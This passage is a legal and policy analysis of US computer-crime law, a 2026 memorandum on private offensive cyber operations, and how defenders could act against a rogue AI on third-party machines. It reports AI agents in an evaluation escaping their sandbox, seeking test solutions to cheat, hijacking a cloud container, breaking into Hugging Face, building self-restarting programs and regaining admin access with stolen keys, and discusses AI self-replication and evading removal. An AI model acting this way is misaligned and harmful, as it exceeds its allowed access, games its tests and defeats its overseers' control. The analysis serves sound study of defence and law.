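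The program covers two kinds of operation. A cyber surveillance operation involves entering a system without the owner's authorization, or going beyond authorized access, to collect information while trying to remain undetected. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys a system or the information on it. If a foreign gang were behind the password guessing, a company in the program could conduct a surveillance operation by breaking into the gang's server to copy its list of stolen passwords, or an effects operation by wiping the server. The CFAA would ordinarily prohibit both.

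The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, a US person or US interests. It cannot be an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under that government's direction. This still covers a gang that takes only some of its orders from a foreign intelligence service. However, "group" is an awkward word for an AI system acting alone.

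The memorandum also directs officials to assume that a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This matters a good deal in Russia, where criminal and government hackers are hard to tell apart (DiMolfetta, 2026, *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*). Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, think the presumption may mean that the administration wants to disrupt groups that secretly work for foreign states. The presumption does not determine how Moscow would react to an attack on one of its proxies.

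A company cannot choose a target and start. Under the White House's rules, an operation goes through several stages:

1. The company passes a review of its skills, staff and security, and signs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security.
2. It proposes an operation. It may use threat information from private firms or public agencies with which it has commercial agreements, and it must disclose those agreements to the center.
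3. The program's two executive directors, one from each department, review the proposal. Officials also check that it would not interfere with the work of other bodies, such as the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies.
4. The directors give written approval and direction before the company acts.

The payments company would probably only supply information at the second stage. Cooper and Chertoff expect the operations to go to established defense and intelligence contractors and to small firms that specialize in offensive work. They add that the memorandum gives no new protection to victims that share information with those firms, so the payments company would still rely on the 2015 Act when it handed over its logs.

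Among other safeguards, the departments may, but need not, require a company in the program to keep a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The memorandum also calls for rules that let smaller companies in, and a million dollars would be a serious obstacle for some of them.

The executive directors may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "critical outcomes". It does not prohibit such operations outright, and Cooper and Chertoff point out that it leaves open whether someone more senior could approve one. A company that comes to believe an approved operation may have a critical outcome must notify the center immediately.

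A company must also stop if it discovers that it has exceeded its approval, for instance by unintentionally targeting a US person or a computer in the United States. It must then limit the collected information it keeps and notify the center, which informs the Justice Department. A company that followed the gang's traffic and found itself inside the design studio's server would have to leave, even if it could see the password-guessing program and easily delete it. The duty begins only when the company discovers the mistake, so it doesn't cover harm done before then, and Cooper and Chertoff find it unclear what remedy someone like the studio would have.

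Activity can sometimes be directed at a US person, but the procedures must ensure that it first receives whatever authorization the law requires, from a judge or otherwise. A company that needs a warrant to act against the studio's server has no obvious advantage over the FBI.

The position of innocent owners abroad is less clear. If the gang had hijacked a dentist's server in Belgium, the memorandum would not require the company to stop merely because the dentist was innocent. Officials must ensure that operations target only criminal groups, but the public text does not explain how to treat a dentist's server that a gang is using. The dentist would still have whatever rights Belgian law provides.

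### Whether section 1030(f) protects the companies

A president cannot suspend the CFAA by memorandum, and this memorandum requires the program to comply with the CFAA. Cooper and Chertoff conclude that the program appears to rely on section 1030(f), which exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. No court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for such an agency.

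The argument for the companies is reasonably strong. The exemption covers an agency's "activity" regardless of who carries it out, and agencies have always acted partly through contractors. The memorandum also requires companies to work exclusively on the government's behalf and under its supervision. If officials select the target, give written directions and watch the work, it is natural to call the operation the government's own.

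However, the exemption names agencies but not anyone who assists them. It would be least likely to apply if officials merely signed a plan that a company had designed around a commercial client's information, because a court might treat that as private hacking despite the government's approval.

The company would also have to show that the activity was "lawfully authorized". The memorandum refers to the departments' existing lawful authorities, so the companies can do no more than the departments could. Federal investigators who have taken down botnets or removed malware have usually had court authorization, worked with foreign partners, or both. Courts have therefore had little occasion to decide what the exemption allows without a warrant. Cooper and Chertoff think the answer for this program will probably depend on each operation's details, including its location.

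Even if section 1030(f) fully covered a company's actions, it would exempt them only from the CFAA, and state computer crime laws and foreign laws would still apply. Federal officers have some immunity from state prosecution when they carry out their duties, but whether private companies share it is uncertain. Companies also have no general immunity from federal prosecution, so Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the government would have to address that risk in the contract or a separate letter.

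Companies could also face civil suits. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity, but Cooper and Chertoff read a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor as limiting that immunity to actions the government specifically ordered or authorized. A precise written approval would therefore help a company in court much more than a vague one. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) give a similar warning in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*.

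AI tools make this risk harder to control. Suppose the directors approve the destruction of the gang's server in Romania. The company gives the work to an AI agent, which finds a connection to the studio's server and deletes the program there too. The government did not approve or supervise the second deletion, so the company would struggle to describe it as an agency's activity. Its legal position would be much the same as if it had never joined the government program. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that agents which exceed their limits could cost a company its bond or expose it to lawsuits "at machine speed". The memorandum nevertheless encourages the center to use automation to streamline the government program.

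### Where the program stood in late 2026

The executive directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish operating procedures, and they cannot approve any operation until they do. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies.

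By early December, there was no public sign of finished procedures or an approved company. That is weaker evidence that neither exists than it would be for an ordinary program, because parts of the procedures must follow a classified annex and the government may prefer not to name its contractors. The directors' first status report is due by 8 February 2027, 180 days after the memorandum, but it goes to White House officials, and the memorandum does not require them to publish it.

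The unresolved question of pay could delay the program. Cooper and Chertoff note that federal law generally prohibits agencies from accepting voluntary services, so companies cannot work for free. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded in August that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the effort succeeded. Two months later, details on at least pay and legal protection were still missing.

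### Comparing the routes

To stop the program running on the studio's server, the payments company should start by contacting the host and the studio. It should report to the FBI at the same time, since neither step prevents the other. The program described in the memorandum might eventually help if a gang abroad is responsible.

| Route | Who acts | Whose approval | Speed | Geographic reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
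| Report to the host | The host | None beyond the host's own decision | Sometimes hours; an average of more than eight days in abuse.ch's 2019 figures | The host's own equipment, in any country |
| Civil court order | Registries and hosts, at the plaintiff's request | A federal judge | Under two weeks to disable most Trickbot servers, after a long investigation | Companies that American courts can reach; others only if they cooperate |
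| Law enforcement removal | The FBI | A federal judge, by warrant | About six weeks for the Exchange web shells; about 16 months for PlugX | Computers in the United States; foreign partners act elsewhere |
| August 2026 memorandum | A vetted company under federal supervision | Both executive directors must coordinate, with written approval for each operation | Unknown | Foreign criminal groups abroad; the company must stop if it reaches a US system unintentionally |

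## The Act applied to a rogue AI on third-party infrastructure

So far, the intruder on the design studio's server has been a person running a simple program. Suppose instead that the program is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the authority of those responsible for it. It chooses its own targets without instructions from anyone. Congress wrote the 2015 Act with human attackers in mind, and some of its terms do not fit this case well.

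### When a rogue AI is a "cybersecurity threat"

The Act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its data. An AI system that has escaped its developer's control therefore counts as a threat only if it takes such an action.

Guessing passwords clearly fits the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat, which does not require a human attacker or an intent to cause harm. The word "effort" in the definition can naturally describe software trying one password after another, though someone might object that only a person can make an effort. Congress almost certainly did not mean to exclude computer worms, which were already spreading without human control in the 1980s. The developer's approval of the AI's task makes no difference, because the relevant authorization comes from the owner of the system under attack.

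The Act is harder to apply to an AI that pays for its computing and attacks nobody. Suppose an AI copies itself out of its developer's data center and rents a server. The copying is a threat under the Act because it breaches the confidentiality of the developer's files. Running on the rented server may not be a threat, because the host agreed to run its customer's software and the software is not trying to harm any system.

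The developer could answer that the definition covers anything that "may result" in an unauthorized effort, and that a system that has broken out of one network may well break into another. Congress strengthened this argument by keeping "may result" instead of "reasonably likely to result". The argument is fairly strong if the AI is scanning other networks for weaknesses, but much weaker if it is only writing product descriptions for paying clients. The definition concerns actions, and in the second case nothing the AI is now doing leads toward an attack.

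The AI has probably lied to open its account, since few hosts knowingly rent to software. The Act's definition of a threat excludes an action that solely breaches a consumer's terms of service, so a false name on an ordinary consumer account would not be enough to make the AI a threat. The exclusion may not apply to a business cloud contract, which is not obviously a consumer agreement. But a breach outside the exclusion must still meet the rest of the definition, and a lie about a customer's name rarely harms a computer system.

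The host's contract presumably lets it close the account for that lie, whether or not the AI meets the Act's definition of a threat. But without a threat or a vulnerability, the host cannot use the Act to override the wiretap laws when it reads the customer's traffic. A warning to other hosts may also not count as a cyber threat indicator, in which case section 106 might not protect the host from a suit over it.

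### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using them to test how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they got out and searched for material that would help them complete the test, including its solutions. Hugging Face also concluded that they were trying to cheat.

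The agents worked from a base on Modal, a cloud company in New York. A Modal customer had put an application online that would run code for anyone, without a password. The agents took control of its container, a compartment that keeps one customer's software apart from others'. Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident* says the agents did not compromise the platform itself or any other customer's work. They also kept tools and stolen data in someone's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI counted four accounts at four services in all, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026).

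The dates below come from OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's technical timeline. Schneier (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in the test; staff decide they need not stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and takes it offline; testing resumes two days later |
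| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face recovered (02:28); agents take control of the container on Modal |
| 11 July | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's production systems (04:38) and later run commands there (16:07) |
| 13 July | Last recovered action (14:14); Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
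| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside its systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the total down by day and shows that 44 percent of the actions took place on 11 July, once the agents were inside. The total includes only the actions investigators could recover, and most of those achieved nothing.

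Hugging Face puts the agents' first command with full control of the outside container at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first code they ran there at 08:30. This difference does not affect the legal analysis, because both companies agree that the agents controlled the container about two days before they entered Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face could do

The 2015 Act was in force throughout July, under its second extension. Hugging Face did not need anyone's consent to defend its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company also used AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial AI services had blocked this work because their safeguards could not distinguish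 a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers.

The law did not slow this part of the response. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion, but nothing combined their alerts into a single urgent warning. The company has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

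Hugging Face was a host as well as a victim. The agents sent commands and collected results through public datasets on its platform, and some of those datasets were under accounts whose credentials had leaked. The company could block the datasets and lock those accounts because they were on its own system, but it would have to honor its contracts with users.

Hugging Face had no such authority over the container on Modal. Late on 12 July, the agents connected that container to Hugging Face's private network. The company could disconnect it, because the network was its own. But joining a firm's network does not make another party's machine the firm's own system, so the connection gave Hugging Face no right to log in to the container.

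The company did get something out of the container, however. Its timeline mentions a "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion, during which it retrieved some of the agents' logs from their outside base, and it used those logs to reconstruct the attack. The summary does not specify how the company reached them or whose consent it had. That matters a good deal:

- If Modal or its customer handed the logs over, the transfer was probably lawful. Records of an attack are likely to qualify as cyber threat indicators, and the Act's permission to share them overrides the Stored Communications Act.
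- If Hugging Face read the logs through the open application, it could rely on the Ninth Circuit's view that a public site with no password has no gate. The 2015 Act would not cover this, since leaving an application open is not written consent.
- If it got in with a password or a connection that the agents had set up, it probably lacked authorization, because an intruder has no permission to pass on.

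Written consent from Modal's customer seems unlikely. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had deployed the application. Modal could still have provided the logs. If nobody gave permission, copying the logs was much less intrusive than wiping the container would have been, but the CFAA's access offense does not require damage.

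### What Modal and its customer could do

Modal could filter the container's traffic or disconnect it from the network. The Act covers both steps, because the agents were attacking Hugging Face "through" Modal's system and the open application was itself a vulnerability. Modal would also have been protecting its own property from misuse. It is less clear whether Modal could go inside the container and delete the agents' tools, since a host may need its tenant's written consent for that. In its public statement, Modal recommends that customers require passwords and restrict outgoing connections, but it does not mention whether or when it shut the application down.

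The customer had the clearest authority to act. It could have deleted the agents' tools, closed the application, or agreed in writing to let Hugging Face do so. But a victim has to identify the customer before it can ask for that consent. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites an Axios report linking the application to CyberGym, an earlier test by the Berkeley researchers behind ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running. One of those researchers, Jingxuan He, did not know who had set up the application.

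The customer had carelessly let anyone run code through the application, so the agents were perhaps authorized to use it at first. OpenAI reports that they then exploited the application to gain full control of the container, which is harder to describe as authorized. The question hardly matters under the 2015 Act, because nobody had authorized the attack on Hugging Face that followed.

### What OpenAI could do

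Only OpenAI could stop the agents, because the models ran on its computers, and it needed no one's permission to do so. It began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had been free of the agents for just over six days, and the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed the problem only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them, and its own dates support Reuters's main point.

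Outside its own systems, OpenAI had no more authority than Hugging Face did. OpenAI's agents had created the files in the storage account, but the files were on someone else's system. OpenAI describes "a controlled process" for preserving and removing the publicly accessible ones. Copying public files carries little legal risk, but to remove them OpenAI would have needed consent from the account's owner or the storage service.

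The Act's permission to share information was more useful to both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and the same storage account, in its own investigation. By comparing these details, the companies learned that they were probably investigating the same attack. They had been in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

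Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the CFAA, and compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. The cases differ on intent. Robert Morris deliberately released a program that entered other people's computers, and a federal appeals court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. A prosecutor could cite the company's decision to resume testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal server, but that looks more like recklessness than intent. Hugging Face would not need to prove intent in a negligence suit.

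### Can an AI keep hold of outside machines?

In July, the agents used outside machines to relay traffic, run tools and store files, but the models stayed at OpenAI. The agents stopped when OpenAI shut the models down. To survive a shutdown, a rogue AI would need to copy its model files to machines its developer does not control and keep those copies running.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 controlled tasks that test the separate steps of self-replication: obtaining money and computing power, copying model files, starting new copies and keeping them running. The models it tested could rent machines from cloud providers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The best of them,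 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is far weaker than the models in the July intrusion, so the results are a poor guide to what current models cannot do.

The events of 2026 are better evidence of what agents do when nobody has asked them to acquire machines. On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated OpenAI research task found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that relayed their traffic. Nineteen minutes later, they set up another under a second account. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

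In July, agents kept control of the container on Modal for the whole four and a half days. According to noze, they also built self-restarting programs across eleven machines inside Hugging Face. The agents often began work in an empty environment, and Hugging Face's timeline, as reposted by skybrian, describes them rebuilding their tools each time and continuing. This suggests that entering the container and deleting the agents' tools would have delayed them but not stopped them.

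The agents could also regain access they had lost. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a stolen key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators of an internal server again, without needing a program that had stayed running. A host that deletes everything suspicious from a machine may therefore lose control of the machine again if it overlooks a copied key or password.

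None of this amounts to an AI running independently on outside computers. The agents took machines and accounts that others had left exposed, and did not have to pay for the computing their models needed. Dubach also cautions that one test with reduced safeguards cannot show how often agents will behave this way. But the agents managed several of the necessary steps while pursuing a different goal, which raises the question of how the law would apply to an AI that managed the rest.

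### A cooperative host in the United States

Suppose a rogue AI can run without its developer's computers, and one copy has taken over a virtual machine that the design studio rents from an American host. The copy is attacking the payments company from that machine. The host reads the abuse reports it receives and wants to help.

The host can disconnect the virtual machine from outside, which ends the attack even if the AI keeps running. Pausing the machine would also stop the AI and preserve its files for investigators, but the host would be legally safer with the studio's written consent. With that consent, the payments company could clean the machine itself, since this would also protect the studio.

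The AI's developer needs the same written consent as the payments company, even if the developer is the best judge of which files to delete. Writing a program does not give a firm rights over every computer the program reaches.

In this case the Act gives defenders nearly everything they need, but they can't reach anything the copy sent to other machines before the host disconnected it. The host's logs may show where it went, and the host may share them, but any action on those machines depends on their owners.

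### An account paid for with stolen money

The AI might instead rent the virtual machine itself, using a false name and a stolen card. If it then attacks the payments company, the host may treat the AI as a threat and disconnect it.

The host also has a stronger case for erasing this machine than it had for erasing the studio's. The main argument against entering a tenant's virtual machine is that the tenant has a right to refuse. An AI is not a legal person and cannot hold that right, and the person whose name it used never rented anything. The host owns the hardware, and nobody else has an obvious claim to what is on it. The host should still check that the account is a sham, because if the AI hijacked a real customer's account, the machine may hold a legitimate business's records.

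The cardholder cannot consent to defensive measures on the machine either, because being fraudulently charged for a computer does not make it theirs. They can report the charge, however, and if the payments company handles the payment, it can decline the charge without needing permission from the 2015 Act. A host that goes unpaid will usually close the account.

If the AI attacks nobody, the Act is less useful. Paying with a stolen card is fraud, but fraud against a bank is not necessarily an effort to harm a computer system. The host could argue that the AI obtained access by deception and is occupying computing capacity that others could have used. The Senate committee did not consider heavy use of bandwidth a threat in itself, but it was referring to authorized activity, so its view does not settle the matter. The host can avoid the question by closing the account for fraud.

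The harder problem for the host is noticing that a customer is a rogue AI. An AI that pays on time and draws no complaints looks like any other customer, so the host has little reason to investigate until the owner of the stolen card objects. If the AI had earned the money instead, the host would not get even that warning.

### A host abroad that does not answer

If the copy of the AI runs at a foreign company that ignores the payments company's repeated requests, the payments company does not have the written consent the Act requires, however serious the attack is.

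The payments company may block the host's addresses on its own network and share them with other firms, which may block them too. If enough firms do, the copy can reach few American targets from that host. The company can also ask the networks that connect the host to the internet to cut it off, or seek a court order against any American domain registry the AI depends on. These steps isolate the copy but leave it running, and the AI can look for a relay elsewhere, as the agents did in July.

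The machine itself remains out of reach for the payments company, and for the FBI too unless the local police agree to help.

### Copies on many hosts at once

The Act applies to each host separately. If the AI runs on fifty hosts, each may act on its own machines but has no authority over the other forty-nine, and no one has to coordinate their responses.

Removing only some of the copies may achieve very little. If forty of fifty hosts remove their copies within a day, and each of the ten surviving copies makes four more, there are fifty again. The last few hosts matter most, and they are likely to be the ones that do not read the notices they are sent. The AI also need not pay for new machines if it can find ones that their owners have secured poorly. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) concludes from the July attack that the best models without safeguards will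 find a flaw if one exists.

The Act does make it easier for hosts to act together, because its antitrust exemption covers help they give each other in stopping a threat. They could agree to disconnect every known copy of the AI at the same moment, so that no copy has time to react to the loss of the others.

The AI's developer could give hosts a digital fingerprint of the model's files to search for, though an encrypted or slightly altered copy would not match it. A host may scan its own systems for a cybersecurity purpose, but section 108(g) leaves in place any promise it has made not to look inside its tenants' machines. If some copies pay for their hosting and are not attacking anyone, hosts would have to argue that attacks by other copies make these copies a threat too. That argument is fairly good if the copies are in contact with one another, but weaker otherwise.

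### Whether an AI can be a "foreign group"

The August 2026 memorandum allows supervised companies to break into the systems of foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime, which may seem to offer a way to reach the machine abroad. If a foreign gang runs the AI, the gang is the target and the AI is one of its tools. The program might also cover a foreign host that knowingly keeps a criminal AI online for money, because the host's operators could themselves be a criminal group.

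The memorandum probably does not cover an AI with no people behind it. The best argument for coverage is that many copies working together behave like a group. In July, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, shared stolen credentials and developed rules for settling conflicts between their actions. But the target must be a group that commits crimes, and federal criminal law applies to persons. Software cannot be prosecuted or form criminal intent in the legal sense, so a set of programs probably cannot commit a crime by itself.

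"Foreign" is no easier to apply. An AI has no nationality, and a copy can move between countries in minutes. Possible tests include where its machines are, where its developer is based, or where the attack began. The July agents would not have been foreign under the most obvious of these tests, since they came from a company in San Francisco and worked through a customer of a company in New York.

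Hugging Face did not know that at the time. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind it, and an official might reasonably have suspected a criminal gang abroad. Had the program existed then, a company could have traced the intrusion to Modal's customer and then to OpenAI. That company would have had to stop as soon as it discovered that it had unintentionally targeted an American company or computer.

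A warrant suits copies on American machines better, though it raises a similar difficulty. When the FBI asks one judge for access to damaged computers in five or more districts, it must be investigating a violation of the CFAA's damage provisions, and only a person can violate them. Investigators rarely know at the start that no person is responsible, so they can usually show probable cause that someone committed a crime. A new warrant would be harder to justify months later, after the FBI had concluded that the AI was acting alone.

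## Should firms be allowed to act beyond their own networks?

If a rogue AI runs at a foreign host that ignores complaints, no American firm it attacks may lawfully enter the machine and stop it. Some lawyers and legislators have proposed letting victims of cyberattacks pursue the attacker on other people's machines. They mostly had ransomware gangs in mind, but their reasoning also applies to a rogue AI. It has four premises:

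1. A dangerous AI will run on machines that its victims do not control.
2. The hosts of those machines, and governments, will sometimes be too slow to stop it.
3. A private firm could find the AI on those machines and stop it accurately.
4. The law is what prevents the firm from doing so.

Even if all four are true, a wider permission makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### Machines that the victims do not control

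Human attackers already work through other people's computers. *Shot in the Dark* (Parker, 2022) quotes a Justice Department manual, which warns that most attacks come from the compromised systems of "unwitting third parties". A rogue AI would have an extra reason to use such systems, because its developer can switch off the developer's own computers.

There is less evidence that an AI can keep itself running there, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on models that stayed at OpenAI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, calls a loss of control increasingly plausible and cites signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. Those signs are a good enough reason to decide in advance who may act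 against an AI that survives on its own, though they don't prove that one could.

### Slow hosts and slow governments

Hosts took more than eight days on average to remove reported malware sites in abuse.ch's 2019 figures, and the FBI needed about six weeks to start deleting the Exchange web shells. The FBI has few people for this work. *Delegating Hacking Back* (Stener, 2026) cites 2024 testimony to Congress by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director. Wray said that even if all of the Bureau's cyber staff worked only on China, hackers backed by the Chinese government would outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. The Bureau was also investigating more than 100 kinds of ransomware.

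The PlugX case is probably the best evidence for letting firms act beyond their own networks. The security company Sekoia took over the spying program's server 11 months before the FBI obtained its first warrant, and had the means to delete the program long before any government acted.

Officials might respond even more slowly to a rogue AI, because they might not recognize the emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no shared framework for governments and developers. They recommend written escalation procedures, regular exercises, and containment measures that developers prepare in advance.

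Opponents of hacking back can fairly say that these reforms would reduce delays without letting anyone break into a stranger's computer. But faster procedures don't help when a host refuses to act, so that is where the case for a wider permission is strongest. Many such hosts are in countries where entering their machines carries the greatest legal and diplomatic risk.

### Finding the right machine

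To target an AI accurately, a firm has to know which machine it is running on. An Aspen Digital essay on hacking back explains why this is difficult. Attackers route their traffic through commercial cloud services, hijacked home routers and private network services, so the machine sending hostile traffic may only be passing it along. In July, Hugging Face could trace the attack to the container on Modal. Wiping that container would have removed the agents' tools without affecting the models directing them.

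A firm is more likely to flag the wrong machines if it searches for copies of the AI that have not attacked it. Suppose a scanner checks a million rented machines, 100 of which hold a copy. It detects 99 percent of the copies and wrongly flags one in every thousand clean machines. It will flag 99 copies and about 1,000 clean machines, so about ten of every eleven flagged machines will be clean. A firm that traces an attack should do much better, since the machines it finds have at least sent hostile traffic. Searching for exact matches with the AI's model files would also be reliable, but it would miss copies that the AI had encrypted or altered.

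A firm may also need to know who is behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested how officials might handle that question. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025 with 50 participants in total, including current and former government officials. They played the president's senior national security advisers during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power systems. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

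The participants thought the United States should prepare for a military confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had attacked, but they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. The country could hardly do both, and a private firm that broke into Chinese servers during that first week could have made cooperation harder just when it was most needed.

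The participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. A data center's operator can isolate it without knowing who the attacker is. The exercise shows only how people reasoned about an invented crisis, but their difficulty in identifying the attacker was realistic. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only a week after removing them.

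### Harm to people who share the machine

Even if a firm targets the right machine, that machine may hold other people's work. If the payments company enters the design studio's server and deletes the wrong files, the studio may lose its customers' orders. Aspen Digital adds that a counterattack can spread to connected networks that played no part in the original attack.

One reply is that the firm should pay for any such harm. In 2014, the legal scholar Shane Huang proposed letting victims strike back if the response was necessary and proportionate and the attack was continuing or repeated. According to Parker, the victim would be strictly liable for all damage to third parties, even if it had been careful. It would owe the attacker only for unnecessary damage caused by its negligence.

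Strict liability would discourage reckless firms, and it would be fairer to the studio than a rule that requires the studio to prove carelessness. But the studio would have to find out who had entered its server, and the firm responsible would need enough money to pay. If the server controlled a hospital's equipment, no payment could undo the harm.

Supporters can answer that the attack may do more harm than the response. Losing a studio's website for a day is a small harm if it stops an AI that is shutting down hospitals. That is a good argument in an extreme case, and common law has long allowed people limited, nonviolent self-help to recover stolen property. But the victim would decide whether the response is worth the harm it causes, and a stranger would bear much of that harm.

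### Retaliation and foreign law

Supporters of hacking back argue that it could deter attackers by making attacks riskier and more expensive. This may be true of a criminal gang, but it is hard to know whether it would deter an AI. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted an analysis of the AI's motives because they could not predict its behavior. An AI with many copies might not be deterred by losing one, or it might retaliate against the firm for the intrusion.

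People may retaliate too, and Aspen Digital describes a cycle in which each side sees its own attacks as defense. Stener reports that Rob Joyce, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, worried that even a narrow permission would lead to "unqualified actors bringing risk to themselves, their targets, and their governments". Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, has warned that hacking back could start wars. That danger is greatest if a foreign government believes the US government approved the intrusion.

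Congress could remove the CFAA's penalties for an American firm that enters a server in Romania, but it could not make the entry lawful there. The firm's employees could face arrest if they traveled to Romania, and the server's owner could sue. Broader permission under American law would therefore be most useful for entering machines in the United States, where victims can already ask hosts, courts and the FBI for help.

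### Removing one copy or all of them

Deleting one copy of an AI stops the attack from that machine, but the other copies survive. The payments company can already legally get much the same protection by blocking the machine's address on its own network. Hacking back offers more than blocking if it helps to eliminate the AI altogether.

Whether removing copies of the AI reduces their total number depends on how fast the AI copies itself. Suppose defenders remove a share *r* of the copies each day, and each surviving copy then makes *g* new ones. The number of copies changes by a factor of (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) each day, so it falls only if *r* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). Defenders must therefore remove more than half of all copies daily if each survivor makes one new copy a day, and more than 80 percent if each makes four.

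A firm that can reach one copy in fifty makes almost no difference, but supporters of hacking back can use the same arithmetic. If each surviving copy makes four more a day and hosts remove exactly 80 percent daily, the number of copies stays the same. If victims could also remove half of the remaining copies, the total removed would rise to 90 percent and the number would halve each day. Hacking back could therefore help the hosts considerably, provided that many firms did it accurately and at the same time.

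Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, considers how the United States might act alone against an AI that had spread around the world. He assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, so he includes measures that would be absurd against anything less:

- **Nuclear explosions at high altitude.** These could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but it might take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would protect many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
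- **An internet shutdown.** The government could try to disable the 13 root servers that help computers turn domain names into numerical addresses. A capable AI might simply use the numerical addresses.
- **Specialized AI tools.** These would spread to the machines where the rogue AI was running and compete with it or remove it.

Vermeer describes two tools of the last kind. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into computers and stay there, so a private firm that released either one without the computer owners' consent would violate the CFAA.

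Each tool would also be hard to control. An off switch would let people stop digital vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, so restrictions that kept it under human control could make it too weak. Its makers would have one advantage, because they could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal computing power.

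Past experience with self-spreading software is discouraging. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that the NotPetya worm caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017, even though its makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. The makers of a defensive worm would have better intentions, but their worm would also have to spread through networks they had never seen.

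Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He also concludes that planning with partners in advance could allow fast local responses instead of one drastic global action. His paper does not assess localized measures such as cutting power to a data center, so it is not evidence that those would fail.

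### Whether the law is the obstacle

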